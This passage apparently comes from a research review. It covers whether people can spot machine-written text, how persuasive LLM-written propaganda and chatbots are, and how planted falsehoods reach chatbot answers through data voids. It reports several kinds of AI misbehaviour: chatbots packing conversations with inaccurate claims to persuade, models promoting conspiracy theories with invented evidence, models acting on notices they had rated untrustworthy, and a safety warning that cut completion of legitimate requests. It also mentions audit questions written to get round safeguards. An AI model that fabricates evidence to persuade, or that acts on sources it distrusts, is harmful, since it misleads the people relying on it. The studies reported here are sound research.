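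Some people have learned to recognise machine text by working with it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge whether English non-fiction articles were machine-written. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and a model wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four freelancers who never used chatbots, or used them only for things other than writing, flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used chatbots to write or edit, flagged 93% of the machine articles and about 4% of the human ones.

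The majority vote of the five was wrong on one of 300 articles, some of which came from other models or had changes meant to disguise them. Five is a small group, but only the first was chosen for performing well. The researchers noticed that this early participant was exceptionally good, recruited four more people with a similar background, and found that they were good too.

The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, while the experienced ones knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Some also noticed when every expert quoted in an article sounded the same. Such knowledge can go out of date. One of the five experienced readers treated slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, which uses both. When the researchers told o1-pro how to avoid the usual signs of machine writing,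 that reader caught none of its articles, although the other four still caught most.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, found similar skill in nine languages. Nineteen people who research or work with language models judged texts in their native languages and were right 87.6% of the time on average. In most of the tests, however, they saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to pick the human one, which is easier than judging one text alone. For an unbiased reader with a d′ of 1, signal detection theory predicts 69% correct on single texts and 76% on pairs. People scrolling through a feed don't have a human-written version of each post for comparison. One specialist who judged Arabic tweets singly was right 50.1% of the time, and even with pairs, another was right only 50.7% of the time on Vietnamese Wikipedia.

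Ordinary readers may be able to learn to recognise machine-written text too. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested 254 Czech speakers on pairs of texts, one of them by GPT-4o. They started with wrong ideas about how rigid and readable machine text would be. Those who received immediate feedback became more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy. Feedback had not helped Jakesch and colleagues' participants, perhaps because they judged single profiles rather than pairs, or because GPT-4o has a more recognisable style than GPT-3.

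Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results don't show how well people would recognise text from the models of late 2026. Frequent users may keep up with the changes, but nobody has tested this.

### Whether spotting a machine helps with the truth

*Interrupting the Chain* gives separate figures for true and false machine-written news, so its results can go on the same scale as the others. In the rows on authorship, H is the share of machine texts that readers called machine-written, and F is the share of human texts they called machine-written. d′ and c are approximate because they come from group averages.

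| Judgement | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of human tweets (Spitale and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.28 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Truth of GPT-3's tweets (same study) | 0.89 | 0.16 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| Truth of machine-written news (Loth and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.34 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Authorship of tweets (Spitale and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Authorship of articles, inexperienced readers (Russell and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
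| Authorship of articles, frequent chatbot users (same study) | 0.93 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 0.1 |

Readers who could not recognise machine-written text could still judge fairly well whether a text was true. It is unknown whether skill at recognising such text also helps readers judge truth. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because their readers seldom seemed to use it as a cue to authorship.

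Recognising that an article is machine-written probably does little to help readers judge whether it is false. In the election articles that Macko and colleagues examined, detectors flagged a only slightly larger share of the fake articles than of the real ones as machine-written. If those rates are accurate, learning that an article is machine-written multiplies the odds that it is fake by only 1.25, which would raise a 10% probability to about 12%. False alarms by the detectors may have shrunk the difference, but machine authorship will probably become an even weaker sign of falsehood as honest newsrooms adopt language models.

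Some readers confuse whether a text is true with whether a person wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain*, readers recognised 58.6% of false machine-written items as machine-written, but only 44.6% of true machine-written items, as if they thought a machine was less likely to tell the truth. A reader who thinks this way could trust a false story because it sounds human.

Authorship matters when a text's credibility depends on who supposedly wrote it. If a language model wrote a mother's post about her sick daughter, or 500 comments from worried residents, those people may not exist. A frequent chatbot user might recognise such posts and comments as machine-written without knowing anything about the subject, but Russell and colleagues tested only articles, and short posts offer fewer clues.

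*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025) suggests that familiarity with a subject helps people to verify real news. In the study, 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries rated ten true articles about South Africa and ten false versions by GPT-4o on a scale from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The South Africans rated the true articles more accurately than the other participants did, but the false ones less accurately.

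The averages support a simpler explanation, that the South Africans rated everything higher. They gave the true articles about 3.4 for believability and the false ones 3.5, while the others gave them about 2.9 and 3.2. Neither group could tell the two apart, and both found the false articles slightly more believable. GPT-4o had kept most of each real article and changed a few details, for example by adding unnamed insiders who questioned an official's motives. Even a well-informed reader may have no way to rule out such details from memory.

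### Outside the survey

Asking people to judge a text in a survey puts them on their guard. In one small study that Ramos reviewed, participants who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which customers, unprompted, accuse a book of being machine-written, but it does not establish how often they are right.

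Surveys also remove information that readers normally use to judge a story. Someone in the reservoir town would see who had posted the story and might know that the account was two weeks old. They could ask a neighbour, look at the water company's website or wait to see whether the local paper reported it. People who score badly on an isolated paragraph may do much better with this information. But it can also mislead them if a website has copied the local paper's design or a trusted friend has shared the story. Loth and colleagues acknowledge that their site left out social endorsement and the algorithms that decide what people see.

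Accuracy may also depend on attention, and few people spend half a minute on each post in a feed. Spitale and colleagues' participants spent between 20 and 29 seconds on an average tweet, and half of the judgements in *Interrupting the Chain* took more than 34 seconds. The slower half of those judgements were right about truth 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the faster half. Participants chose how long to take, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful people.

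Most of the time, readers do not judge whether a post is true. In a survey, a person with no opinion about a story must still rate it, and the researchers will count the answer as right or wrong. On a phone, the same person might glance at the headline and scroll on.

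## Whether machine-written falsehoods change beliefs

A reader can fail to recognise that a story is false without changing their beliefs or behaviour. Researchers look for such changes in several ways. In the town with the reservoir, they could ask residents whether they believe a specific claim, for example that the water company has found a parasite. They could ask how far residents agree with a broader claim that no water test could settle, for example that the company puts profit before safety. They could also ask whether residents would share the story, or observe whether anyone buys bottled water.

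One of these outcomes can change without the others. A resident may doubt the story but share it in case it is true, or believe it and keep drinking from the tap. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people can also come to think better of a message without changing their attitude to its subject.

### How a survey experiment estimates persuasion

Comparing people who happened to read the parasite story with people who did not would reveal little, because residents who already distrusted the company are more likely to have read it. Researchers avoid this problem by recruiting, say, 2,000 residents and having a computer choose at random which half reads the story. Chance then spreads the distrustful residents roughly evenly between the two groups. The estimated effect is a difference in means:

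effect = average answer of those who read the story − average answer of the control group

If readers put the danger at 48 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the control group puts it at 40, the story raised the average by 8 points. Part of that difference may be luck. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000) ≈ 2.2 points

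With 300 people in each group, the margin of error would be 4 points, so a small study can easily miss a 3-point effect. An average also doesn't show how the change is spread, since an average of 8 points could mean that every reader moved 8 points or that one in ten moved 80 while the rest didn't move.

### Propaganda articles by GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, started with six short articles from real covert campaigns, probably linked to Russia or Iran. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's thesis, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples. GPT-3 then wrote three articles per topic. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each rated four of the six theses without reading about them, as a control, and the other two after reading an article on each.

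| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the thesis |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all versions | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, better prompt and best version of each | 52.7% |

When a person discarded two of the 18 articles or edited the prompt, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the propagandists'. The 52.7% figure is less reliable because it seems to use the version of each article that scored highest in the survey itself. A propagandist would not know in advance which version that was, and picking the highest of three uncertain scores tends to overstate how persuasive that version is.

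The original articles and GPT-3's both had large effects, but under conditions that favoured persuasion. Respondents answered straight after reading, nobody had contradicted the article, and many had probably never thought about the subject. One thesis was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Someone who has just read this and knows nothing else about it has some reason to agree. Readers did not need much confidence in the source to agree either, since only 38.7% found the original articles trustworthy.

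The comparison between human and machine articles is more reliable than the estimated size of either effect, because both kinds were tested under the same conditions. GPT-3 is long out of date, and the researchers expected its successors to be at least as persuasive. The smaller survey of DCWeekly's articles also found no clear loss of persuasiveness after the site switched to AI.

### Belief and sharing

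Song, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, compared human authors with ChatGPT in June 2023. They showed 801 people in Spain and 800 in the UK short articles about three false claims: that electric cars emit harmful radiation, that a dictionary's new definition of "woman" had changed the British citizen registry, and that a COVID-19 vaccine had created a new blood type. Each article supported the claim, opposed it or was neutral. Participants rated how much they believed each text. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 8 in one place and 1 to 7 in another.

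The researchers concluded that authorship made no significant difference overall, but ChatGPT's articles scored 0.35 points higher than the human ones in an analysis that controlled for clickbait headlines and abusive language. The biggest gap, estimated at about 1.3 points, was for articles denying that the vaccine had created a blood type. For articles supporting a false claim, the gap was only 0.2 to 0.4 points. ChatGPT's clearest advantage was therefore in writing accurate articles. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it compares the credibility of texts and does not show that any of them changed a belief.

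*Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) found a similar result in a much larger survey of 27,227 people in 27 European countries, held in May and June 2025. Each person saw eight news items about the war in Ukraine, half of them false and half of them produced by GPT-4o, which also made the pictures. Participants judged 34% of the false items "mostly" or "completely" real, compared with 57% of the true ones. They gave the same ratings to 47% of GPT-4o's items and 44% of the human ones, although Stefkovics and Gere had predicted that people would find GPT-4o's items less believable.

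An item's truth made less difference to sharing. Participants said they might share 26% of the false items and 34% of the true ones. These are only stated intentions, and what people actually share also depends on what a platform shows them. The survey covered one heavily reported war, and people may react differently to a subject they have heard nothing about.

Older experiments also found little difference between machine and human persuaders. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, in which AI and humans were equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. Newer chatbots have since become more persuasive than humans in conversation.

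### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

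A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Conversations moved opinion by roughly 10 points and messages by roughly 7. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results may be compatible, because a gap of about 3 points is hard to detect without a large sample.

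Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then varied the chatbot. Giving the model personal information about the participant, so that it could tailor its arguments, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Training a model with ten times the computing power added an estimated 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training had effects 3.5 points apart. The effect was 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be persuasive and 10.6 when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence.

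The researchers also built a second model that predicted which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it raised the persuasive effect of a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching one of the GPT-4o versions. CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, probably ran models of that size on its own servers. An operator would still need thousands of recorded conversations to train the second model.

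Persuasiveness rose by about 0.3 points for each checkable claim in a conversation, but accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims increased. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, chatbots made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. This amounts to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive combinations, and about one across all conditions.

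The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to fabricate information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model told to produce many facts apparently runs short of accurate ones. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally by asking for the most persuasive chatbot available.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

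By 2026, chatbots could persuade people more effectively than skilled humans could in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with people at arguing for British policies. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The models moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

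The chatbots' speed explains much of the gap. They wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of human replies, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (correlation 0.05).

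The same team tested behaviour as well as opinion. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. The money was real, but the sum was small and the charity was genuine. A false appeal might work less well, and donors might be more careful with £50.

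### Voters in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the American study, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 to 100 before the 2024 presidential election. Czarnek told Science in Poland that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These shifts were about four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

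David Rand, another author, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect". The shifts were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, perhaps because fewer of them had fixed opinions of the candidates. Chatbots had less effect on people who already supported the candidate, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, but those people's support also had less room to grow.

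The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts. But in the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warned that models' knowledge varies across political subjects, and that models can spread more inaccuracies on one side than the other even when told to be truthful.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Policies and candidates are mostly matters of opinion, so these experiments do not show whether a chatbot can make people believe something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories false. The researchers then randomly assigned each person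 to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
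| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

No group discussed a neutral topic, but the comparison hardly needs such a group because the side each person's chatbot took was assigned at random. The gap of nearly 26 points in the first row must therefore come from the conversations. On average, truth had no advantage over falsehood, but it produced more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

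Telling the model to be accurate made it about two-thirds less persuasive when it promoted a theory, but barely less persuasive when it argued against one. Sometimes a model told to promote a theory gathered accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did promote the theory, it could still persuade people by selecting true facts and leaving out context, as the reservoir article did when it misled readers without a false sentence.

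The table omits GPT-5.2 because it usually refused to promote the theory it was given. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three recent models complied at least 88% of the time, after the researchers had allowed them to invent evidence. The gap between companies therefore reflects how they build their models rather than what chatbots are able to do.

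After the first experiment, a chatbot rebutted each false claim in a second conversation, and belief fell to nearly 6 points below where it had started. This shows that a rebuttal can reverse the new beliefs, but it doesn't show that they would fade without one, and few readers of real propaganda get a personal rebuttal within minutes.

Willingness to share a theory changed differently from belief in it. In the experiment with the four newest models, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. The model's arguments against a theory cut the proportion willing to publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that proportion by 8 or 9 points with Claude and Grok, and chance could explain even those increases. People may be more cautious about endorsing a doubtful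 claim under their own name than about half-believing it in private. Nobody published the posts, so the survey setting may also explain the caution.

### Repeating the result

Arguing against a conspiracy theory is harder when little is known about the event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of whether a chatbot can do it. The first involved 472 people, days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The second involved 1,042 people, after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them held some conspiratorial view of the event. In both tests, discussing the theory with a chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points compared with discussing something else with one. Reading a list of the known facts lowered belief less than the conversation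 did.

The drop is smaller than the 11 to 13 points GPT-4o produced with older theories. The participants differed too, so the shortage of evidence is only one possible reason. In the Trump conversations, the chatbot relied less on facts and more on urging people not to draw conclusions yet.

Rand co-authored both conspiracy studies, the study of voters and the one with 19 models, so results from unconnected teams are especially valuable. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026) found that chatbots weakened conspiracy beliefs about health in the Netherlands and Germany, even though people knew they were talking to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025) had already found that such conversations work when people think the chatbot is human. The arguments seem to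 matter more than who people think is making them, at least when the chatbot is trying to correct a falsehood. Independent teams have done less to test the finding that chatbots can persuade people to believe falsehoods.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. About a third of the effect on voters remained after about the same time. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of their participants, most of whom had talked to a chatbot or a human persuader about ten months earlier. The chatbots' effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither group gave detectably more about four and a half months later.

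An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Still, only about one-seventh of the effect of a single conversation remained months later. Nobody knows whether regular conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

The evidence is mixed on whether debunking chatbots affect belief in later conspiracy theories. Two months after the Trump experiment, a gunman hid on Trump's property. Participants who had talked to the chatbot were less likely than the others to think the truth about this second incident would stay hidden. The chatbot in the Kirk experiment had no such effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a Michigan church, although belief in conspiracy theories in general was about 3 points lower.

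### From paid participants to real audiences

People in an experiment are paid to read what the researchers give them, but outside it they choose what to read. Conversations in the study of expert persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would give a stranger's chatbot that long to change their mind about a policy. Participants in the 2025 study did continue for seven exchanges on average when they could have stopped after two without losing any pay, but they had already agreed to take part and had nothing more interesting on the same screen.

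A campaign's effect on a whole population is a product:

average change = share of people reached × effect on each of them × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose that 400 of the reservoir town's 20,000 adults talk to an operator's chatbot, and that each moves by 12.9 points. The town's average moves by 0.26 points. If the effect fades as it did in the follow-up, 0.04 points of that shift remain after ten months. Doubling the number of people reached would move the average as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive messages are, so reach can matter more for mass persuasion. Operators usually get little attention, as the real influence operations showed.

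The people who do pay attention may also differ from the participants. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues chose undecided people, so they do not know how far a chatbot would move a firm sceptic. Participants who used AI often were harder to persuade, while those who trusted it more were easier. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people were less open to correction on economic questions when they thought the chatbot was politically biased. The voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that real campaigns might not produce the same effects. AI might be more persuasive when people don't know it is trying to persuade them, or a suspicious public might stop listening to it whether or not its purpose is disclosed.

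Voters hear from both candidates, whereas a control group in an experiment hears nothing from the other side. If two equally good chatbots argue with the same person, their effects may largely cancel out, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that the two sides are about equally persuasive. But this only works if the same person hears both. The water company may not learn about a rumour in a private Facebook group for a week, and an invented story about an obscure official may never attract a rebuttal. One side may also have access to a more persuasive model, which could decide the contest.

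### Close contests and willing users

A small effect can still decide a close election. In a two-candidate race with a million voters and a margin of 5,000 votes, switching just over 2,500 votes from the winner to the runner-up changes the result. If one conversation in 50 switched a vote, that would take about 125,000 conversations, or one for every eight voters. The one-in-50 rate is invented, and the experiments don't show the real one, because a person whose preference moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote the same way.

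Even so, the calculation shows that the dispute depends on how many voters an operator can draw into conversation. A campaign that can text every voter might manage 125,000 conversations, and political campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A covert operator with a few thousand fake accounts and no followers would struggle to reach that number. The fading of the effect would protect voters less than it seems to, because an operator could wait until the last week before the election, when there is little time for the effect to wear off or for anyone to reply.

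The other way to get attention is through chatbots, which people now seek out. Hundreds of millions use them every week, some to ask about politics, and a person who asks a question is likely to read the answer. Whoever controls the answers therefore avoids the hardest step, which is getting people to read them. This is usually the company that runs the chatbot, and if it wanted to favour one side, it could reach more people than any of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI have exposed. An outside operator lacks this control, so a resident who asks an ordinary chatbot about the reservoir will hear about the parasite only if the operator's story has got into the material the chatbot draws on.

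## How planted falsehoods reappear in chatbot answers

A published falsehood can get into a chatbot's answer in two ways. The chatbot may find it on the web while answering, which is called retrieval, or the developer may have collected it months earlier as training text. Retrieval can bring a story into answers within hours. Training takes far longer, but afterwards the model can repeat the claim without searching, and the user gets no source to check.

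### Retrieval and data voids

If a resident of the town with the reservoir asks a chatbot whether the water contains a parasite, the chatbot turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. Software then copies passages from some of those pages into the model's input, next to the question. The model continues this text, so it is more likely to describe a parasite if several of the passages do.

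Search engines rank pages partly by how well they match the query. The planted article has "parasite" and "reservoir" in its headline, while the water company's page of test results may list chemical levels and never use the word "parasite". No newspaper has covered the story yet. Researchers call a topic a data void when it has so little reliable material that unreliable material fills the search results. An invented event always starts in a data void because nobody else has had a reason to write about it.

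A void can persist even after established news outlets report a story. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, traced one such case for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. They cited a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 that showed a plane over Iran on a route of the Luxembourg airline Cargolux. The site's flight history showed that none of the flights in question had entered Iranian airspace, and Cargolux denied the story. By then, Britain's *Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had already reported it.

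Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether the flight data showed that China had sent military aid to Iran, and six repeated the claim as fact. A chatbot that relied only on well-known outlets would have done no better, because those outlets were wrong, and Talbot and Olson add that a chatbot cannot call the airline to check. An automated X account run by Perplexity, which makes a search-based chatbot, cited "multiple credible reports" as confirmation. Reports that all rest on one screenshot do not confirm one another, but a model may treat them as independent because they appear on separate pages.

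Models can also recognise a dubious source and follow it anyway. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models false notices, some of them requesting payments or passwords, and asked how credible each was. They then told the models to act on the notices in a simulation. The models carried out the harmful action for between 27% and 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Four of the five were fairly small open-weight models. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best result. A warning about misinformation cut its harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its completion of legitimate requests from 89% to 48%.

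### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The social network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the stories about Zelenskyy's luxury purchases. Storm-1516 had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election campaign.

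The Council on Foreign Relations reports that almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard's researchers found Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeating the false claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, repeated it too. Because a fake video did accuse him, a plain "yes" would be literally true but misleading, so a good answer has to explain where the accusation came from.

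The Council attributes the failure to a data void. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) appeared on 21 October, and until articles like it were available, a search could return little besides the accusation. This plausibly explains Gemini's and Copilot's answers, but it fits AI Overview's less well, because the pages it cited did not mention the matter. Unsupported statements are fairly common in these summaries. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews. Most of the unsupported claims had no citation, and a few were invented.

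Chatbots can repeat misinformation even after fact-checkers have corrected it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. The models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact-checks.

Nobody has reported how many people saw the false answers about Talarico. The Council argues that chatbots gave the story "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and helped it reach a broader audience than any social media meme could. The first point is reasonable, but the second can't be checked, because only the video has a published audience figure. People who asked a chatbot about the accusation had probably heard of it already, so the answers more likely confirmed the story for them than introduced it. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterm elections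 a month earlier.

### Why audits give different rates

NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated the false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard attributes the rise to the chatbots having gained web search and stopped declining questions. Talbot and Olson's June edition and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) give the rates for the two preceding months.

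| Month | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The doubling from 18% to 35% depends partly on how we treat unanswered questions. In August 2024 the chatbots answered only 69% of the questions, so the error rate among the answers they gave was 26%, and it rose by about a third to reach 35%. Correct debunks also became more common, so if a refusal to answer counts as a failure, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in a press release. None of these measures reflects that, for someone about to vote, a refusal is better than a falsehood but worse than a correct answer.

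NewsGuard also chooses new claims for each edition, and some are harder than others. The rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as it had risen in the whole year. The chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month, so results from two Augusts are not enough to establish a trend. An earlier test also gave a high rate because of the claims it used. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reported a rate of 32% that June, two months before the 18% result, from questions based entirely on stories by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who spreads misinformation from Moscow. The chatbots often cited his fake local news sites as reliable sources.

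The results for individual chatbots are even less certain, because each score comes from about 30 questions on ten claims, and a few difficult claims can change it a great deal. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. Web search cannot fully explain this change, because Perplexity was already built around search in 2024.

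How often a chatbot repeats a falsehood also depends on how the question is worded. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* explains that NewsGuard asks some questions neutrally, words others as if the claim were true (leading questions), and designs a third kind to get around the model's safeguards (malicious questions). Suppose a chatbot repeats the falsehood in 15% of answers to neutral questions, 25% to leading ones and 65% to malicious ones. The average is 35%, but an honest user would get the falsehood 15% or 25% of the time. Malicious questions test how easily someone can steer the model, which is a different problem from planted falsehoods reaching people who ask in good faith.

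In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same chatbots again in May, also on ten claims, but its public announcement does not give the rate.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard jointly tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each story, but no malicious ones, and put all 30 to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access. The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six rejected the premise.

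To count as a debunk, an answer had to start correctly, analyse the claim accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR called an answer muddled if it did only some of these things. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation.

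NPR also entered the questions into four search engines. A results page failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. For this comparison, a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines. AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than either, although they debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries usually debunked them, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

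This audit is the most useful because it compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse than it is for most Western users. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 summaries. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" summaries contained helpful context and links.

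The stories were also up to seven months old, and NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15. The Talarico test took place within a day. A chatbot could do well on NPR's questions and still fail on a new story, because people have had time to publish accurate information about an old one. In a working paper that NPR describes, Wack, who also studied DCWeekly, found that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

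Audits of chatbots' answers to ordinary questions count several kinds of failure, so headlines can accurately report very different rates from the same study. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, covers answers to general questions about voting in the United States. It rated 29% of the English answers incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but only 6% were inaccurate. Two gave the wrong date for Election Day. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their answers about elections. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error.

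NewsGuard has a commercial interest in reporting high failure rates, because developers use its data to train and restrict their models, and high rates make that data look more necessary. Its joint test with NPR still produced a fairly favourable result for chatbots. The larger problem for outsiders is that they cannot rescore audits whose questions and answers they have not seen.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

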